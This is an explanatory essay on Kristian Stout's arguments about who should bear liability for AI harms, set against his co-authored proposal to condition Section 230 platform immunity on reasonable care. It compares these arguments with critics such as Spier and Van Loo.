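# Kristian Stout on liability for AI harms and the lessons of platform liability

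## Who is Kristian Stout, and what is the dispute over liability for AI harms?

Kristian Stout is director of innovation policy at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a nonprofit research centre. He writes on competition, telecommunications and artificial intelligence. Part of his work on AI is about liability, including who should pay when an AI system contributes to an injury, and on what terms. He also co-wrote a paper on a closely related problem, the responsibility of online platforms for what their users do.

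Kristian Stout came to law from computing, according to his ICLE staff profile. He worked as a web developer, was chief technology officer of SendAFrame.com and lectured in computer science at Rutgers University, where he also earned his law degree. He has since sat on a Federal Communications Commission advisory committee on broadband.

ICLE's funding matters here because AI companies have a lot of money at stake in liability rules. In *About Us*, ICLE describes itself as "independent, privately funded". It accepts no government grants, belongs to no university and does no contract research, and it says its support comes from "affiliated institutions, industry partners, and individuals who believe in our mission". It doesn't name the industry partners or give amounts there, so readers can't tell whether they include an AI developer. That is a reason to check the arguments closely but a poor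 reason to dismiss them, because the platform paper argues for more liability than American technology companies now carry, which would be an odd position for an industry advocate.

### The texts

Stout's views on liability lie scattered over several documents, most of them joint work.

- November 9, 2021: ICLE's *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, a white paper on when platforms should answer for their users' conduct. The journal version, *Who Moderates the Moderators?* by Manne, Sperry and Stout (2023), bears the date March 22, 2023. Geoffrey Manne is ICLE's president and Ben Sperry a senior scholar there.
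- June 12, 2023: *ICLE AI Accountability Policy Comments* by Stout, Albrecht and colleagues (2023), a filing by six authors to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce.
- March 27, 2024: Stout's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a second filing to NTIA, about AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download.
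- September 2024: comments that ICLE sent to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on the misuse of AI models. They name no author, but they cite the platform paper and apply one of its main ideas to AI.
- Undated: a remark to the news outlet NextGov about an executive order on state AI laws, which ICLE reproduced in *Kristian Stout Quoted in NextGov on Federal and State AI Regulation*.

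Only the 2024 NTIA filing and the NextGov remark are Stout's alone, and even in the filing he writes as "we", on ICLE's behalf.

### One bad answer from a chatbot

A hardware chain puts a chatbot on its website. A customer who has already poured bleach down a blocked drain asks what to try next, and the bot recommends an acid cleaner. Bleach and acid together give off chlorine gas, and the customer ends up in hospital.

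The AI company that built the model behind the store's bot is the developer, the firm or person that builds an AI model or system. The store is the deployer, the party that puts the system to use in a product, service or organisation. The customer is the user. In this story the user is also the victim, but a user can also be the wrongdoer, such as someone who wants the gas and uses it on a neighbour. Real supply chains have more links. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the LawAI series, has separate stages for model developers, application deployers and end users, with a further stage for "complementary and enabling platforms" between deployers and end users.

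Companies in such a chain have limited knowledge of one another's work. In the request for comment that Stout and colleagues answered in 2023, NTIA observed that a developer may not know how a business client collected its data, and that the client may use the tool in ways the developer never foresaw. The hardware store, in turn, cannot see what went into the model.

To win damages for negligence, the customer must prove that the store or the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Against the store, the customer's lawyer would look for cheap precautions it skipped, such as testing the bot with questions about the chemicals it sells, tying its answers to the manufacturers' safety sheets, or taking it offline after the first complaint. The case against the developer is harder. The lawyer would have to show that a reasonable AI company would have caught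 this sort of error in testing or warned its business clients against relying on the model for safety advice, and the developer holds much of the evidence. The customer must also take reasonable care. If the label on the acid warned against mixing it with bleach, many American courts would reduce the award and some would refuse it.

Under strict liability, the liable party pays once the customer shows that the bot's answer caused the injury, however thoroughly the bot was tested. The outcome then depends almost entirely on whom a court or legislature makes strictly liable. If it is the store, the store compensates the customer and recovers what it can from the developer under their contract. If it is the developer, one company must cover injuries caused by its model at every business that uses it, including those that use it carelessly. The customer put nobody else in danger and so owes nobody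 anything, though a defendant could still cite the customer's reckless misuse to reduce the claim.

Product liability law holds makers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products, and it mixes strict liability with negligence. A fault in a single unit, such as a cracked cap on a bottle of cleaner, brings strict liability. When the complaint is about a bad design or a missing warning, courts often ask whether a safer design or clearer warning was reasonably available, which comes close to negligence. The injured customer would argue that the bot's design was defective because it answered questions about dangerous chemicals with no safety check, or that nobody warned customers of its limits. The developer would face the claim as the maker, and the store as the seller and perhaps also as a maker if it had altered the system heavily. The customer would have to show that the defendants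 could foresee how the bot was used, which is easy enough for a drain question put to a hardware store. But the customer would first have to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product rather than a service or a form of speech.

Legislators have begun to address that last point. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would apply traditional product-liability claims to AI developers: design defect, failure to warn and breach of express warranty (a broken promise about what the product does). Mondaq's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies* explains that it would also make deployers liable when they misuse the tools and harm someone. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes proposals in Illinois, New York and elsewhere to treat AI as a product. It also describes bills that closely fit the hardware store example, which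 would make companies pay for harm from misleading or incorrect answers by their customer-service bots. Those bills would rule out the defence that the bot is a separate legal entity. The states have not settled how to divide liability between developers and deployers. Some proposals would make the two jointly liable, while others would protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices.

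### How economists compare the rules

Law and economics, the school of thought in which ICLE works, treats liability rules as incentives and judges them by how people respond. The aim is to minimise the sum of the harm that still happens, the money and effort people spend preventing it, and the cost of running the legal system, including lawyers, courts and insurers. Manne and colleagues quote a compact version, in which the right mix of enforcement "minimizes the total costs of misconduct and enforcement". A rule that ends all injuries can score badly on this test if it does so by eliminating a useful service.

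For a single precaution, the same reasoning yields the Hand formula, which takes its name from Judge Learned Hand, who set it out in a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A party owes a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Strictly, P is the part of the probability that the precaution would remove. Suppose that a filter for chemical-safety questions costs the store $10,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 million injury from 3% to 1%. Then B is $10,000 and P × L is 0.02 × $1,000,000, or $20,000, so a store that goes without the filter is negligent. Staff who read every answer before it goes out might remove the last 1% as well, but that is worth only $10,000 a year. If they cost $300,000, the store does not owe them. Stout brings up the formula in his 2024 filing, as a contrast to European rules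 that attach a presumption of risk to whole categories of AI model.

The same figures show that negligence and strict liability can lead to identical precautions. A strictly liable store would also buy the filter, because its $10,000 cost is less than the $20,000 it saves in expected payouts, and would also decline to hire the readers. Customers bear the remaining risk of $10,000 a year under negligence, but the store bears it under strict liability, which gives the store a reason to ask whether the chatbot is worth running at all. Strict liability also changes legal costs, because courts don't have to decide whether the store took reasonable care, but more injured people have a claim worth bringing.

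All of this assumes that the store is the right party to put pressure on. Writers in this tradition generally want liability to rest with the least-cost avoider, the party able to prevent a harm at the lowest total cost to society. Manne (2023), in a short piece also titled *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, says the common law, the body of law that judges build up case by case, regularly places liability there, even where someone else directly caused the harm.

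The least-cost avoider can be hard to identify. The hardware customer can easily read the label, but has just received confident advice that contradicts it. The store knows what it stocks and sees the complaints. The developer can correct the model once for thousands of businesses, but may not know that one of them sells drain acid. If the bad advice came from the model's poor grasp of chemistry, the developer can probably fix the problem at the lowest cost. If it came from an outdated manual that the store uploaded, the store probably can. Sperry (2024), in *A Law & Economics Approach to Social Media Regulation*, also allows for exceptions. He considers social media users the usual least-cost avoiders, but thinks platforms are sometimes better placed to monitor and control harm.

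Courts and legislatures will get some of these judgments wrong, so the calculation should include error costs, which are the losses from wrongly penalising harmless conduct and from wrongly excusing harmful conduct. A jury might punish the store for a freak error that no sensible test would have caught. Other stores would then switch off their bots, or set them to refuse every question about cleaning, and customers would lose the good answers. A jury might instead excuse a store that never tested anything, and its competitors would learn that they can save the $10,000. Wrongly penalising harmless conduct is more serious when speech is involved. Sperry warns of collateral censorship, in which an intermediary removes lawful speech because it fears liability for unlawful speech.

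### Why Section 230 keeps coming up

Section 230, a US law of 1996, generally bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that others supply, and a companion provision protects services when they moderate that content. Section 230 became the usual comparison for AI because it is the best-known case of Congress exempting a young information technology from much of ordinary liability law, and it is old enough for people to argue over the results. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that no third party wrote the advice about the drain.

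People draw very different lessons from Section 230. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a commentary on AI policy, lists social media with COVID vaccines and rocket launches as innovations that enjoyed some waiver of liability. It adds that the law has treated software in general leniently, and that AI may end this. The list cannot show how those industries would have fared under ordinary liability rules. Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that the economic case for platform immunity fails because platforms can profit from tolerating bad actors and can now use automated monitoring. They consider a better design more urgent as AI advances. ICLE takes a position between full immunity and repeal, in which protection depends on reasonable care. It also complains that hardly anyone in the debate weighs costs against benefits rigorously.

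People also disagree about whether to rely mainly on lawsuits. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sorts the proposals for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, into three types. The stick is liability. The carrot is immunity in exchange for safeguards such as outside audits and public disclosure, on the theory that companies will be more open about their practices if that openness can't be used against them in court. The net is a no-fault compensation scheme, which would pay the hospitalised customer quickly without deciding who was to blame. But a store with immunity has less to fear from giving a bad answer, and a compensation fund does little to deter bad answers unless careless companies pay more into it.

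Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that liability after the fact is inadequate on its own for the most advanced models, and in some respects perverse, because society relies so heavily on the developers themselves to discover the dangers. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to make sure, in advance, that developers investigate and reduce those risks. Stout's two NTIA filings lean instead towards law that develops case by case in response to harms that have already occurred.

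## What did Stout argue about the liability of online platforms?

In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Manne, Sperry and Stout propose that platforms keep their Section 230 immunity for users' conduct only if they take reasonable steps against illegal and tortious behaviour (a tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue). The proposal targets conduct that is already unlawful, such as fraud, true threats and child pornography. They leave aside the dispute over whether platforms remove too much conservative speech or too little misinformation. In the paper's executive summary, published by ICLE, they call the bills on both sides of that dispute "legal non-starters under the First Amendment".

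### Paying for someone else's wrong

Tort law usually holds the person who did the harm liable. Collateral liability extends to a third party who didn't do the harm but could have prevented it, typically a business with some special relationship to the offender or the victim. Manne and Stout give offline examples in an op-ed about the paper, RealClearPolicy's *Section 230 Debate Obscures Some Real Concerns* (2021). Hotel owners, bar owners and operators of private parks may be liable for what other people do if they knew, or should have known, that customers or the public would come to harm. An easy case would be a hotel that keeps renting out a room after learning that its lock is broken. If a burglar gets in, the police may never find him, but the hotel could have prevented the burglary cheaply by replacing the lock.

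The authors draw their theory from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, whom they quote at length in ICLE's 2023 journal version. Kraakman treats punishing wrongdoers directly as the normal strategy. It sometimes fails because wrongdoers lack the capacity or information to respond to penalties, and more often because penalties high enough to deter them would cost too much to impose. Even then, he would make a third party liable only if that lowers the combined cost of enforcement and the remaining misconduct. By that reasoning, the hotel has to provide working locks but probably doesn't have to post a guard on every corridor.

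### What Section 230 leaves undeterred

American courts had begun to work out rules of this kind for online services before 1996. Spier and Van Loo (2025) review the two main cases in *Foundations for Platform Liability*. In 1991, a federal court likened the online service CompuServe to a library and refused to hold it liable for a defamatory post that it had no reason to know about. In 1995, a New York court held Prodigy liable for an anonymous user's post because Prodigy moderated its boards, which made it resemble a newspaper. A service could therefore lower its legal risk by not moderating. Congress removed that incentive in 1996 with Section 230.

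In a recorded debate, the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Section 230, Common Law, and Free Speech* (2022), Stout called Section 230 a good thing overall, said it was "not completely unreasonable" given what people knew in 1996, and ruled out total repeal. But he and his co-authors object to how far its immunity now reaches. Spier and Van Loo collect examples. One court protected a dating site after somebody set up a fake profile of an actress that brought unwanted visitors to her home. In 2009, another court dismissed a claim against Craigslist by a person shot with a handgun that the buyer had got anonymously through the site.

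The gunman and the impersonator remain liable, but Stout and his co-authors argue that the law is only one of the things that keep people in check. People also hold back because they fear reprisal or disapproval, or because they think the act is wrong. The law and these other restraints are all weaker online. A user behind a pseudonym has little reputation to lose and is hard for victims and police to trace. Much of the damage also comes from people who pass the material on without meaning harm, which makes blame harder to assign. The authors grant that the same conditions produce more lawful speech. Still, they conclude that liability for users alone can deter too little, either because pursuing users costs too much or because the platform's own operation made the harm easier to commit.

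This argument from incentives gives good reason to think that some harm goes undeterred, which few defenders of Section 230 would deny, but a legislator can't use it to estimate how much.

Large platforms have replied that any reduction in their immunity would wreck their business models or "destroy the Internet". According to ICLE's *Geoffrey Manne, Kristian Stout & Ben Sperry on Platform Regulation*, the three authors reject that claim. They doubt that platforms would simply absorb lawsuits. A platform facing more liability could screen its users, moderate earlier, build better reporting tools or buy insurance, and some services might become smaller and more specialised.

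In RealClearPolicy, Manne and Stout reverse the usual argument about start-ups. They suggest that if moderation on Facebook's scale is as hard as people say, and immunity blocks suits that would otherwise succeed, some platforms may have grown larger than they would have under ordinary law. They give no evidence that this happened.

In the abstract of a 2023 lecture on the paper, Manne, ICLE's president, allowed that curtailing collateral liability for platforms "may well be preferable". He argued only that the case for doing so was less well supported than people suppose.

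### The costs on the other side

Of the drawbacks of platform liability, collateral censorship worries free-speech lawyers most. A platform earns very little from any single post and could lose a great deal in a lawsuit over it, so deleting anything doubtful is the safe choice. The authors accept that their proposal would cause some of this, and they explain in ICLE's journal version that they use the word "censorship" intentionally, to keep the loss in view. But they reject treating speech as infinitely valuable, because then no reduction in harm could justify losing any of it. They call it "a tenable position" to give speech a high but finite weight and still reject the proposal.

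Meritless lawsuits are another cost. Section 230 saves platforms legal bills as well as damages, because judges can dismiss cases early. Without it, a platform could win every case and still go out of business, which critics of reform call "death by ten thousand duck-bites". In ICLE's summary, the authors treat legal costs beyond the minimum needed to assign responsibility as pure waste. They don't see damages that a platform properly owes as waste, because those put the cost of the harm on the party best placed to prevent it.

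ICLE's *The Law & Economics of Online Intermediary Liability* (2021), a two-page summary of the framework, adds higher moderation costs, restricted services and fewer start-ups. Courts will also make mistakes, which brings in error costs. In one line, a duty on an intermediary is worthwhile if

harm prevented > precaution costs + lawful activity lost + litigation costs + error costs

The line condenses the authors' longer list, and each term measures a change from present law, not from an ideal. Lawful posts that a platform deletes for fear of liability count as "lawful activity lost", so error costs should cover only the remaining mistakes, such as damages against a platform that had behaved reasonably.

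Suppose that a duty to check people who sell weapons online would prevent $50 million of harm a year. It would cost $15 million in staff and software for platforms, $10 million in lost lawful sales, $12 million in legal costs and $5 million in errors. The total is $42 million, less than the harm prevented, so the duty passes. If meritless suits double the legal costs, the total rises to $54 million and the duty fails. The proposal therefore depends heavily on keeping meritless suits out of court, and nobody knows how many there would be. Stout admitted this in the Regulatory Transparency Project debate. He didn't think anyone could find out until lawmakers started to experiment, so he wanted small changes and "something like an escape valve".

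### The proposed duty and its safeguards

Under the proposal, platforms would owe a duty to take appropriate measures against foreseeable harm from their users' conduct. The measures required would depend on a platform's size, its users and the cost of compliance, so a start-up would not have to do as much as YouTube. ICLE's *A Path Forward for Section 230 Reform* (2021) states that the reform would create no new causes of action, so a victim would still need a claim that the law already recognises.

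The details differ by type of wrong:

- For illegal or tortious conduct that isn't really speech, the duty of reasonable care applies in full.
- For wrongs committed through speech, such as defamation, the platform stays immune unless it failed to remove content that it knew or should have known was defamatory.
- A platform that moderates reasonably is safe even if something harmful slips through. Removing one post doesn't prove that it knew about every copy, so the Prodigy problem doesn't return.
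- A platform that ignores "red-flag" knowledge, meaning that it knew or should have known that particular content was unlawful, has not acted reasonably. It may have to take down material after notice even if it was right to allow it at first.

Speech and conduct will be hard to separate. The fake dating profile consisted of words and pictures, but the harm was that strangers came to a woman's door. Under the first rule, her lawyer could ask whether the site had sensible checks against impersonation. Under the second, the case would depend on whether the site should have known about that particular profile.

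The authors write in ICLE's summary that adding an open-ended duty to the existing American legal system could generate more litigation than most platforms could survive. They therefore pair the duty with procedural rules, which are easiest to follow through a single example, a hypothetical lawsuit by the person shot with the Craigslist handgun.

Well before the shooting, a federal agency would have convened a body of companies and other interested groups to draw up moderation standards, and the site would have certified that it followed them. When sued, the site would file those practices as a "certified answer". In most cases the judge would then dismiss the claim before discovery, the expensive stage at which each side must hand over its documents.

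For the case to continue, the victim would need evidence, beyond the shooting itself, that the site had not followed the standards and that it should have known of the danger, had an opportunity to prevent it and failed to act. The authors also want a heightened pleading requirement, as in fraud cases, so the victim would have to set out the particulars from the start. The government's role would end on a fixed date, after which courts would develop the duty on their own.

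These safeguards would stop many meritless suits, but they would also stop some good ones. Evidence that a company ignored its own standards is usually inside the company. Victims normally get it through discovery, but under this scheme they would have to produce it before discovery begins. Someone who sent the site five complaints and kept copies could still proceed, but someone hurt by a stranger's listing that others had reported probably could not. The authors designed the safeguards to prevent a flood of lawsuits, and they give less attention to the risk of blocking valid ones.

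In the Regulatory Transparency Project debate, Stout described some of the agency's role. It would run the meetings, collect the results of court cases and report them back so that the standards could improve, but it would have no say over the standards' content. He had no firm view on which agency should do this, though he leaned towards something like NIST's work on technical standards. He thought a proposal for a federal agency that would write the rules itself was legally vulnerable and too centralised. He was also wary of a plan by the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes, which as he understood it would leave a general duty of care directly to the courts, because he expected very large legal costs at the outset.

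Stout's position on defamation in the debate was more cautious than the paper's. In the paper, a platform must act once it should have known that a post was defamatory. Stout suggested in the debate that the obligation might begin when a court declares the post defamatory. The platform would not have to guess, but the victim would wait longer. He also declined to copy copyright law's notice-and-takedown system, under which a platform keeps its protection by quickly removing material after a complaint.

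### Two sceptics

Stout's opponents that day were Adam Thierer and Brent Skorup, both then at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. Thierer considers the American tort system broken because losers don't pay the winners' legal fees and lawyers look for the richest defendant. He questioned the paper's suggestion that a few expensive lawsuits could be acceptable in exchange for optimal deterrence, asking why anyone should expect only a few. He also pointed out that the paper never defines "optimal deterrence".

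Stout conceded that there would probably be more filings, but expected judges to dismiss many of them at the start. He had no formula for the optimum and thought nobody else could have one yet. He called it "almost an emergent fact" that courts would have to discover through cases. His candid answer weakens the cost test as a guide for legislators, who would have to vote on the reform before anyone knew the numbers. Courts may also learn only part of what they need, because they hear from people injured by harmful posts but rarely from people whose lawful posts a platform quietly deleted.

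Skorup doubted that economic analysis could be separated from free speech. He would allow exceptions to Section 230 only for material that nearly everyone considers low-value, that software or non-experts can recognise, and that platforms can remove without also removing much lawful speech. Revenge pornography meets all three conditions, unlike defamation. Stout preferred a general standard because he thought single-issue exceptions were too narrow in some ways and too blunt in others. The exception for sex trafficking that Congress passed in 2018 lends his view some support. Spier and Van Loo report that it was widely criticised for failing to reduce trafficking and for causing harmful side effects.

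### Spier and Van Loo's stronger case

Kathryn Spier, of Harvard Law School, and Rory Van Loo, of Boston University, agree with much of this diagnosis. They too think liability should fall first on the person who does the harm, but often can't because that person is anonymous, abroad or too poor to pay. They also explain more fully why platforms won't fix the problem on their own. Harmful users still count towards the audience that a platform sells to advertisers, and their provocative posts keep other people on the site. Fraudulent advertisers and sellers of dangerous goods pay the platform directly.

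A platform's incentive to keep people safe depends partly on who gets hurt. Harmed users may leave, which gives the platform some reason to protect them, but this incentive is weak when users can't see the risks or find the service hard to quit. The platform has almost no such incentive to protect bystanders, such as a person who has never joined a social network but appears in a fake pornographic video there. Spier and Van Loo consider the case for liability strongest for these victims, but American law on platform immunity doesn't distinguish them from users.

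Spier and Van Loo also argue that impracticality is no longer a valid excuse for platforms. YouTube took more than 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022, over 99% of them automated, and Facebook disables more than a billion accounts a year. These figures show that platforms can act on an enormous scale, but not how often they are right, and matching an upload against a known song is far easier than deciding whether an accusation is false. Spier and Van Loo don't ask for perfection, and they would accept a notice requirement where a platform can't readily detect the harm itself.

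Manne, Sperry and Stout would agree with Spier and Van Loo that economics doesn't justify broad immunity, and both groups treat the danger to lawful speech as a reason to design liability carefully. Spier and Van Loo also think a fault-based rule could give platforms adequate incentives in ordinary cases, but they go further in several ways. They see a case for strict liability where a platform is a conduit for something like child pornography and reasonable precautions can't prevent the harm. They would allow punitive damages where most victims never sue. They also suggest presuming that users cannot protect themselves unless the platform proves otherwise. By contrast, the ICLE plan puts the heavy burden of proof on the victim once the platform has filed its certified answer.

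They also want courts to ask what a platform can do, rather than what it has done. That is hard to reconcile with a safe harbour based on agreed industry practice. If detection tools improve faster than the standards, a platform could comply fully and still do much less than it is able to.

Their treatment of damages puts collateral censorship into numbers. Let H be the harm that a user's content does to others, B the benefit to other users and R the platform's revenue from it. The content does more harm than good when

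H > B + R

Suppose a piece of content causes a victim harm (H) of 40, gives other users a benefit (B) of 15, and earns the platform revenue (R). If R is 10, the content should be removed, and a platform liable for the full 40 will remove it. If R is 30, total benefits are 45 and the content should stay, but a platform liable for 40 would lose 10 by keeping it, so it removes it. Setting damages at H − B, or 25, corrects this, because the platform then keeps the content when R is 30 and removes it when R is 10. However, the victim collects 25 for an injury of 40, and a court has to estimate the monetary value of other people's enjoyment of the content. Spier and Van Loo accept that the measurement would be imprecise, and reply that the present law in effect sets damages at zero in every case.

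They also cite some evidence on whether liability stifles innovation, a drawback the ICLE authors list. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that manufacturers facing low to moderate liability risk spent more on research as the risk rose, and that spending fell only at high levels of risk. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found fewer new medical-device patents where states had capped damages for pain and suffering. Neither study covered online platforms, though, and makers of surgical instruments don't have to judge what millions of strangers write.

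## What has Stout said about who should answer for AI harms?

Stout's fullest treatment of AI liability is the June 2023 filing to NTIA, which he signed with five ICLE colleagues. Stout and his colleagues want the law to pursue people who misuse AI rather than the companies that invent it. Near the end, however, they also suggest that NTIA study a strict-liability or product-liability regime for AI, which would "put the onus on AI developers" to ensure that their products behave properly. In his later filings, Stout develops the argument for pursuing misusers but leaves out the suggestion to study developer liability.

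### Cameras and video recorders

NTIA had asked how to hold AI systems accountable, using a definition of AI that Stout and colleagues thought could cover virtually all software. Comparing AI to photography, they argue that if cameras were brand new, people could imagine a vast number of ways to do harm with them, but a single accountability framework for all cameras would be absurd. Laws that apply to everyone already cover the harmful uses, such as secret filming. When a burglar films a house before breaking in, the law addresses the spying and the burglary, but usually not the camera.

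When a technology makes a particular harm easier, the authors would weigh how likely people are to use it harmfully against how likely they are to use it harmlessly or well. Their model is the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on Sony's Betamax, the first consumer device that could record television programmes for later viewing. The plaintiffs wanted Sony held liable when customers used it to infringe copyright. Sony won by five votes to four. The Court held that recording a programme to watch later was fair use, and that Sony was not liable for customers who did infringe, because the machine was capable of "substantial noninfringing uses".

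Stout and his co-authors rely on the second holding and say they are not proposing a fair-use doctrine for AI. They also stress that illegal copying remained illegal afterwards, that prosecutors kept bringing cases, and that the government never set up a licensing scheme for video recorders.

They allow for exceptions. Many places ban switchblades and throwing stars because legislators thought these weapons had few lawful uses. But many poisonous chemicals remain on sale as cleaning agents or fertilisers, and a general-purpose AI model is plainly more like those chemicals.

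The Betamax case, however, settles less than it seems to, because the plaintiffs complained about what customers did with a machine that worked properly. If a recorder had caught fire and burned down a house, its noninfringing uses would not have helped Sony.

### Pursuing the wrongdoer

Under the heading "Focus on the harm and the wrongdoers, not the innovators", Stout and colleagues say in the filing that people who misuse AI should face legal consequences. They give three examples: a property developer who uses AI to screen out buyers by protected characteristics, a criminal who finds a new way to commit fraud with ChatGPT, and someone who makes a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person) to further a crime. They expect that any attempt to make misuse impossible would fail, because bad actors would find a way round it, and would discourage useful tools in the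 meantime.

The authors discuss deepfakes at the greatest length and regard them as the latest form of forgery. They consider a bill then proposed in New York unnecessary because a victim there could already sue for defamation, intentional infliction of emotional distress or unjust enrichment. Federal law on false endorsements might also help, and a victim who owns the copyright in the original photograph could sue for infringement.

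But all of these claims require a defendant the victim can find. In the platform paper, Stout argued that holding only users liable can deter too little, partly because pseudonymous users are hard to trace. Manne and Stout signed both the paper and the filing, and the paper's journal version is dated less than three months before the filing. The same worry seems to apply clearly to an anonymous maker of fake pornography, but the filing contains no answer to it.

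Otherwise, Stout and his co-authors want AI law to emerge from a "bottom-up, case-by-case process", like the common law. They would accept new controls only for a new kind of harm or one that existing law misses, and they want any legislation to be incremental. The drawback is that somebody has to be hurt, sue and get a judgment before anyone knows the rule. In *liability rules and standards*, a page of its report on the consultation, NTIA concluded that the comments showed a need for more clarity about how existing laws apply along the AI supply chain and what new ones might look like.

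### The strict-liability suggestion

NTIA had also asked how accountability could work once companies build models like ChatGPT into other products. Stout and colleagues doubt that explaining a model's inner workings would help, because a full explanation may be impossible and many users are content without one. They point out that most people don't care whether their software was written in C++ or Java, and that "the malfunction and the accountability for the product" are what matter when a product goes wrong. They therefore suggest that NTIA might do better to examine strict liability or product liability. Either would press developers to get their products right and assure consumers that they have recourse. They add that official efforts to promote trust in AI could mislead users, which would strengthen the case for a predictable liability regime.

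This proposal is tentative. It calls for an agency study and doesn't choose between strict liability and product liability or specify which harms the regime would cover. Still, anyone who cites Stout in support of a general liability shield for AI developers has to address it.

Strict or product liability can be reconciled with the rule about wrongdoers if the former covers malfunctions and the latter covers misuse. This is an inference, because the authors never draw that line themselves. When the hardware store's chatbot tells an honest customer to pour acid on bleach, the product has malfunctioned and there is no wrongdoer to pursue. When a man asks the chatbot how to make chlorine gas and uses it on his neighbour, he is the wrongdoer to pursue.

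A misused tool is harder to distinguish from a defective product when the maker could have foreseen the misuse. Courts in product cases often ask whether the maker should have foreseen a misuse and designed against it. A shop's chatbot that tells anyone who asks how to make poison gas could be both a criminal's tool and a defective product.

The filing is also unclear about which company would pay. It says the analysis should focus on the product into which a company has built the AI. In the example, that product is the store's chatbot, which suggests suing the store, but the filing then says the regime would put the onus on AI developers. American law on components offers one way to resolve this. The supplier of a part is generally liable if the part itself was defective, or if the supplier had a substantial role in fitting it into the finished product. Under that rule, a developer would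 have to pay if its model was bad at chemistry, but not if a sound model repeated an outdated manual that the store had uploaded.

### Compliance costs and small rivals

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate committee that the United States needed a central AI regulator. Stout and colleagues respond with an argument that economists call raising rivals' costs. If complying with a regulation costs every company $1 million a year, a company with ten million customers pays ten cents per customer, but a start-up with ten thousand pays $100. The rule may therefore keep out competitors, and that may be worth more to the large company than the $1 million it spends.

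The second version of the argument works through prices. It comes from the economist Oliver Williamson's analysis of a coal company that was accused of conspiring with a union to raise wages across the industry. In Williamson's model, the smaller, higher-cost producers determine the market price. If a regulation adds $2 to their cost per unit, the dominant company can raise its own price by as much as $2. It profits whenever

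price increase > increase in its own cost per unit

If its own costs rise by only 50 cents, it gains up to $1.50 on each unit it still sells. The authors don't accuse OpenAI of wanting this, and they say the effect would follow even if the company had called for regulation in good faith.

They direct the argument at regulation and licensing. It extends to liability only if liability costs small companies more per unit than large ones. Legal fees, insurance and safety testing probably do. Damages are different, because a company with few users will usually injure few people. If every company expected to pay $2 in damages per unit, the dominant company's price and costs would both rise by $2 and it would gain nothing. Damages might even cost a small company less, since it can go bankrupt before paying a large judgment. Courts could also expect less of small companies, as Stout's own platform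 proposal recommends.

### Risk and harm

In the March 2024 filing, of which he is the sole author, Stout distinguishes between risk, which is what an AI system might do, and harm, which is what people can observe it doing to society. He wants regulators to concentrate on harm. He calls many of the risks in the debate hypothetical and compares arguing over them to "shadowboxing".

If a general-purpose chatbot accidentally revealed something about building weapons, Stout expects the developer would treat the disclosure as "a bug to fix, not a feature to expand". As evidence, he points to Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 produced historically inaccurate pictures, including ethnically diverse US senators from the 1800s. Google switched the feature off to fix it, and Stout cites a news report that the company lost $96 billion in market value. He also opposes putting AI development under regulatory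 scrutiny just because some users might jailbreak a model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards).

Gemini is a favourable example, though, because its mistakes were public and embarrassing, and they annoyed the people Google wanted as customers. A company has less commercial reason to hurry when the injury is private or the victim never used the product, which is where Spier and Van Loo consider the case for platform liability strongest.

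Besides lawsuits after harm occurs, Stout accepts stricter review and continuing monitoring for high-risk uses of AI, such as those by the police or the military. He also calls help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons an obvious subject for regulatory control.

Stout comes closest to a theory of liability in his criticism of the European Union's AI Act. The Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that present "systemic risk", which it defines by their capabilities, their reach and the damage they could foreseeably do. Stout thinks this test resembles the Hand formula for negligence. But courts apply that formula to a particular precaution in particular circumstances, while the Act's test covers whole categories of AI. A single model might run both a homework tutor and a hardware store's chatbot, and the likelihood and severity of harm would be very different in each. Stout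 objects that the Act treats both uses as risky because of the model's scale, regardless of those differences.

He is right that a category has no single probability or loss. Some precautions, however, can only be taken once for the whole model, and for those it makes sense to add up the harm across all its uses:

B < P₁L₁ + P₂L₂ + … + PₙLₙ

Suppose that better safety training would cost the developer $5 million and prevent an expected $10,000 of harm at each of 1,000 businesses. The harm prevented at any one business would not justify the expense, but the total of $10 million would. The Hand formula can therefore support some duties at the level of the model, provided that someone estimates the costs and harms. Stout's objection is stronger against a presumption applied without those estimates.

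### Federal preemption and state tort law

During 2025, Stout turned to preemption, the power of Congress to displace state law. In March, he sent the White House his own filing, *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (2025). In it, he called for federal guidelines that would override contradictory state and local rules, and warned against creating "a new cottage industry for AI compliance lawyers".

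On October 27, 2025, Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025) submitted a longer filing, *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They recommend "strategic forbearance", meaning that government should enforce existing laws and gather evidence before writing new ones for AI. They argue that regulating early imposes costs that may be irreversible, while waiting preserves the option of writing a better rule later. In a comment that ICLE (2025) published with the filing, Stout called inconsistent state regulation the greatest immediate threat to that process.

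The three authors ask Congress to stop states from regulating how companies design, develop, train and validate AI models. States would keep their general laws on fraud, discrimination and safety, including tort law. Holding off on new AI rules depends on this exception, because injured people would then have little to rely on except existing laws.

Their precedent is a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight, which barred most federal safety rules for the vehicles until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. In the meantime, they write, "Operators remain liable for damages under common law tort". The precedent is an imperfect match for AI because space tourists receive written warnings and give informed consent, while a bystander injured by someone else's AI system does neither. The Hyperdimensional commentary on AI liability also lists rocket launches among the innovations that received some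 waiver of liability.

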